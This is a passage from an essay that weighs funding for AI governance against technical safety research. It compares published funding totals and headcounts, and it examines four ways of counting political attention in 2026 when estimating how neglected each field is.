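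Short intervals are more useful for testing whether advocacy produces attention. The White House changed its position within about two months of the Mythos announcement, too quickly for new donations to have caused much of the change. Older grants could still have mattered, because the advocates they funded may have prepared the officials who revived the executive order. The case is evidence against the claim that advocacy spending explains most surges of attention, though such spending may still help.

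One bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, does have a direct link to advocacy. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it responds to a statement that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed in July. This link doesn't help much with estimating neglectedness, because signing a statement uses so few resources that it would hardly appear in a total. The signatories also knew what their companies' models could do, so progress in AI is again a possible cause. ControlAI reports giving more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, but, as with its campaign in Canada, there is no comparison group.

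The enabling-condition reading fits the failures in Congress well, but forecasts are better evidence for it than explanations made afterwards. In June, Transformer expected party politics to stop the Obernolte–Trahan bill despite its quality, and in September, Roll Call judged that no bill had enough support. Both were right as of early December.

The same method would have failed for the White House accord. In mid-September the president was calling the danger a hoax, so anyone checking the political stream would have expected nothing from him, but he signed the commitments two weeks later. Participants also disagreed about the state of the window in Congress. Representative Scott Peters said in a July release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that it was closing. By October, Hashim (2026) felt that it was wide open and feared, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*,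 that a weak law would shut it.

January 2027 will provide a cleaner test, because Democrats will take control of Congress then and the timing does not depend on progress in AI. If the bills of 2026 stalled because they lacked a coalition, similar bills should get floor votes in the new Congress even if members talk about AI no more than they do now. If they stall again while attention stays high, the obstacle is probably something else, such as the president's veto or disagreement among Democrats about what the law should require.

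## Ways of recording attention in an estimate

Donors who have to choose between governance and technical research before 2027 can't wait for that test. They have to work from published totals of people and money, and none of the main totals for AI safety includes political attention. The totals also differ in whether they count government employees and company staff, so an estimator has no settled figure to add attention to.

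### What the published totals include

Estimators usually estimate funding by adding up the main funders' grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* describes this method and cites two early results, about $40 million for 2019 and between $10 million and $50 million for 2020. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders, whose figures add up to roughly $566 million for 2025 and a forecast of $1.85 billion for 2026. Some of these funders give money to others on the list, so the totals can count the same grant twice.

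More than half of that money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion likely in 2026. These figures cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people. They leave out governance, which Coefficient Giving handles through separate teams for US and international policy. The largest number in the field therefore doesn't help compare governance with technical research.

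*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) does make that comparison, for 2023, with $18.4 million in grants for governance and $24.6 million for technical safety. It also counts public money, including $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, about a fifth of all the grants it itemises. But it files that money under fieldbuilding, so the governance figure omits the largest public programme in the dataset. Its yearly figures are also uneven. A Georgetown policy centre received $55 million over five years in 2019, or $11 million a year, yet the governance total for 2020 is only $1.5 million. (The dataset has a measure called attention too, but this counts research papers and has nothing to do with politicians.)

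Headcounts can be split more cleanly by type of work. The 2025 count of 1,100 people that 80,000 Hours cites is made up of 620 full-time equivalents in technical research and 489 in governance and other non-technical work. It includes some company staff, such as 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind on the technical side, but its governance list includes OpenAI and DeepMind and leaves out Anthropic.

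Readers found both undercounts and overcounts. One estimated that a technical group listed with 10 staff had about 18. Another, who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. Apart Research appears twice on the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. None of these corrections would change the overall picture much, though the field has grown since.

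### Researchers and advocates

The 489 people in governance do very different jobs. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, counted people working on AI governance in the United States in 2025 and found 202.5 full-time equivalents in research and 55.75 in advocacy, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Dickens cites this estimate in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap* as a reason to favour advocacy.

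Green-Lowe sorted people by job title, using websites and LinkedIn, and did not publish the list. The count excludes the Center's 10 staff, who were about to lose their funding. Counting them as advocates would lower the ratio of researchers to advocates to 3.1. Many researchers also brief policymakers. If each spent a tenth of their time on this and were half as effective as a professional advocate, the ratio would be about 2.8. The estimate comes from someone who wanted funders to support more advocacy, but researchers outnumber advocates under all of these assumptions.

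The evidence on money is weaker. The summary of Dickens's report, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities prepared, puts funding for getting safety proposals adopted at less than 10 percent of funding for research, but Dickens says in the report that he made no serious attempt to measure either amount. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he also calls policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research. The headcounts support this for advocacy, but for governance as a whole the difference is small, at 489 people against 620.

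None of the totals includes what AI companies spend on politics. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* puts the industry's federal lobbying in 2025 at over $100 million. The largest AI safety 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may lobby without limit, spent $310,000. This compares a whole industry with a single group, and ordinary charities do some advocacy too. The essay also counts only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, but a commenter named five more, each worth over $1 million.

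It is sensible to leave out the industry's lobbying, because Dickens judges that companies mostly lobby against safety regulation. At 80,000 Hours' rate of $100,000 per worker, counting $100 million of lobbying would add 1,000 people to the estimate for governance. The field would look three times as crowded, though most of the people added would be working against it.

| Total | What it counts | Government safety institutes | Company safety or policy teams | Industry lobbying |
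|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 headcount | Staff worldwide | Yes | Some | No |
| Green-Lowe | US governance staff | No | Not stated | No |
| Manifund | Philanthropic grants | No | No | No |
| Coefficient Giving | One funder's grants | No | No | No |
| *A Genealogy of AI Safety* | Grants and public programmes | Yes | No | No |

### Official staff time as headcount

The 2025 headcount already includes some political attention, in the form of 135 people at three public bodies: 75 at Britain's AI Security Institute (50 technical and 25 in governance), 50 at the EU AI Office and 10 at CAISI. They belong in the total on the same terms as a charity's staff, because their employers pay them to work on the problem and a donor could have paid others to do some of the same testing and analysis.

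Including government staff in the estimate makes a modest difference. One more worker increases the technical research workforce by 1/620 and the governance workforce by 1/489. If a given proportional increase reduces the risk equally in either field, a governance worker does 620/489, or 1.27 times, as much good as a technical one. Without the government staff, the fields would have 570 and 404 people, and the figure would be 1.41. Governments have made governance somewhat less neglected by hiring people to work on it.

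An estimate should count these staff only for the time they spend on AI risk. A civil servant who spends one day a week on it counts as a fifth of a worker, and one who works on subsidies for data centres doesn't count. Budgets can overlap with other entries in the estimate. Britain's institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million to which philanthropists and AI companies also contribute. Adding the fund to a headcount that includes the researchers it pays would count those researchers twice.

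Whom to include also depends on the purpose of the count. Green-Lowe left out government employees because they are not supposed to campaign for particular policies. That makes sense when comparing researchers with advocates, but it would understate total governance work.

Speeches and hearings are harder to include in a headcount. To convert a three-hour hearing into a number of workers, an estimator would have to guess how long members and aides spent preparing and how much of the session concerned catastrophic risk. If a committee assigned two aides to AI risk for a year, the estimator could count them as two workers. Counting the members' own hours would still leave out their power to pass laws.

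### Four treatments of the same figures

The table starts from 620 technical and 489 governance workers and shows how each treatment of the remaining attention changes the comparison. It keeps the assumption that, attention aside, equal proportional increases do equal good. In the second row, x is the number of workers that the attention supposedly equals. In the third, m is the factor by which attention multiplies the results of governance work.

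| Treatment | Good done by one more governance worker, relative to one more technical worker | Technical research comes out ahead if |
|---|---|---|
| Leave attention out | 1.27 | Never, on these figures |
| Add it to governance | 620 / (489 + x) | x is over 131 |
| Multiply governance's tractability | 1.27 × m | m is below 0.79 |
| Report it on a separate line | 1.27, with the attention described beside it | The reader judges that attention cuts the value of governance work by over 21 percent |

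**Leaving attention out** requires only the headcounts, but it can miss a change in what the work achieves. An earlier version of the same count found about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022, which made a governance worker 3 times as valuable as a technical one. That ratio fell by more than half over the next three years, as politicians began to discuss the risk. If their interest made governance work about 2.4 times as effective, it cancelled out the effect of the extra staff, but the headcounts can't be used to check whether it did.

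**Adding attention to the total** always makes governance look more crowded, because any positive value of x lowers the figure, whatever the attention did. Technical research gets no corresponding entry, yet some attention concerns technical work, such as a minister's request for better tests of dangerous abilities. If everyone agreed that the attention equalled 200 workers, assigning all of it to governance would give a figure of 0.90, an even split would give 1.22, and a split in proportion to existing staff would leave it at 1.27. Which field looked better would therefore depend on where the estimator put the attention.

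There is no agreed value for x either. Adding attention to money or labour requires an exchange rate, and attention has no equivalent of a salary from which to derive one. Its value also depends heavily on when and where people give it.

A rate for valuing hours of political attention that was right for one month and one committee would be wrong for the next. In June 2026 three senior officials revived an executive order that the president had withdrawn. Three members of the minority party in Congress could not have done that with the same hours. Control of Congress changes in January 2027, so a Democratic committee member's hours, spent the same way, will be worth more to a safety bill then than in December.

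An estimator could instead value attention at the cost of obtaining it, by dividing an advocacy group's budget by the number of meetings it held. But what a meeting costs the group may be far from its value in reducing the risk. When politicians become interested in AI, advocates get meetings more easily and the cost of each one falls, so this method would tend to give attention the lowest value when it was most plentiful and perhaps most useful. And since the group's staff are already in the headcount, adding their meetings at cost would count the same work twice.

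**A multiplier under tractability** avoids the exchange rate but needs evidence about results. The obvious method is to compare how similar proposals fared before and after a surge of attention. This doesn't work for federal law, because none of the roughly 150 AI bills of 2023 and 2024 passed, and multiplying a success rate of zero still gives zero. Some state bills have passed, but too few to give a reliable figure.

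A multiplier can also count the same attention twice. Dickens rated AI policy as more promising than technical research partly because regulation was popular with the public, California's SB 1047 had nearly become law, and Congress might be friendlier after the 2026 elections. Those reasons already raised the rating, so applying a multiplier for political interest to it would count them again.

The multiplier may not apply evenly within governance. Suppose a surge doubles what advocates achieve and does nothing for researchers. Advocates make up 22 percent of the US field by Green-Lowe's figures, so the average governance worker would achieve 22 percent more and the figure would rise from 1.27 to 1.54. It would be 2.54 for a new advocate but stay at 1.27 for a new researcher. A donor who applied the doubling to a grant for a research institute would overvalue it.

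Green-Lowe's own argument suggests a different result. In it, policy research supports advocacy as a surveyor supports carpenters, so each researcher does more good when more advocates can use the work. If so, a surge that doubled what advocates achieved would also raise the value of the research they relied on. This is plausible for research on a bill that advocates are trying to pass, but less so for a paper on general principles that no advocate will use.

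Technical research may need a multiplier too. Companies may ignore a safety technique that slows them down unless a law requires it, so political attention that leads to such a law makes the technique more valuable. If attention raised the value of governance work by 50 percent and of technical work by 25 percent, the figure would be 1.52, compared with 1.90 with a multiplier on governance alone. Adjusting only governance biases the estimate, in favour of governance if the adjustment is a multiplier and against it if the adjustment is an addition.

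**A separate line** leaves the figure of 1.27 alone and puts a description of the attention next to it. The description needs a date and a direction, and it helps to know who is paying attention. An entry for the US Congress might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Governance staff worldwide, 2025 | 489, including 85 government employees |
| Members who have publicly discussed loss of control or AGI, mid-2026 | 40 |
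| Main concern of the 21 members who seemed to take AGI seriously, January 2026 | Safety for 11, safety in part for 3, winning a race for 7 |
| Serious proposals on frontier AI, early December 2026 | Three, one with a Republican sponsor; none is law |
| Expected change | Democrats take control in January 2027 |

This takes more work than a headcount, because somebody has to keep the entries current and decide whether each member or hearing supports or opposes work on the problem, which can be difficult for something like a hearing on chip exports to China. The format can also mislead readers, who may see 40 members and conclude that the problem is no longer neglected, or may look only at the staff figure because it is the one that enters the formula. An estimator with a favourite field could also choose the indicators that suit it.

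### Whether a single total is more objective

Some funders may object that recording attention on a separate line leaves out the hardest step, which is deciding how far it should move governance up or down their ranking of causes. Two grantmakers could read the same entry and reach opposite decisions if one sees the attention as an opportunity and the other sees it as a sign that the field is crowded. With a single number, an estimator at least has to treat every cause by the same rule, which matters to an organisation that compares dozens of them.

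The usual reply is that the single number depends on the same judgement, but less visibly. If an estimator treats attention as equal to 100 workers, the figure is 1.05 and governance ranks first, but at 150 workers it is 0.97 and technical research ranks first. Nothing in the evidence favours 100 over 150, yet a donor who sees only the final figure cannot tell that the ranking depends on that choice.

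An estimator could answer the reply by publishing x along with the total, so that anyone could change x. The total would then be as open as the separate line, but it would still imply that one rate holds across months and legislatures. The rate would also need revising every time control of a committee changed.

The objection is right that a description alone gives too little guidance, but the thresholds in the last column of the first table in the comparison can supply some. On the 2025 headcounts, a donor who puts governance first only has to judge whether political attention has lowered the value of the next governance worker by more than 21 percent, not exactly what that attention is worth. A colleague who disagrees can ask which opportunities the attention has used up.
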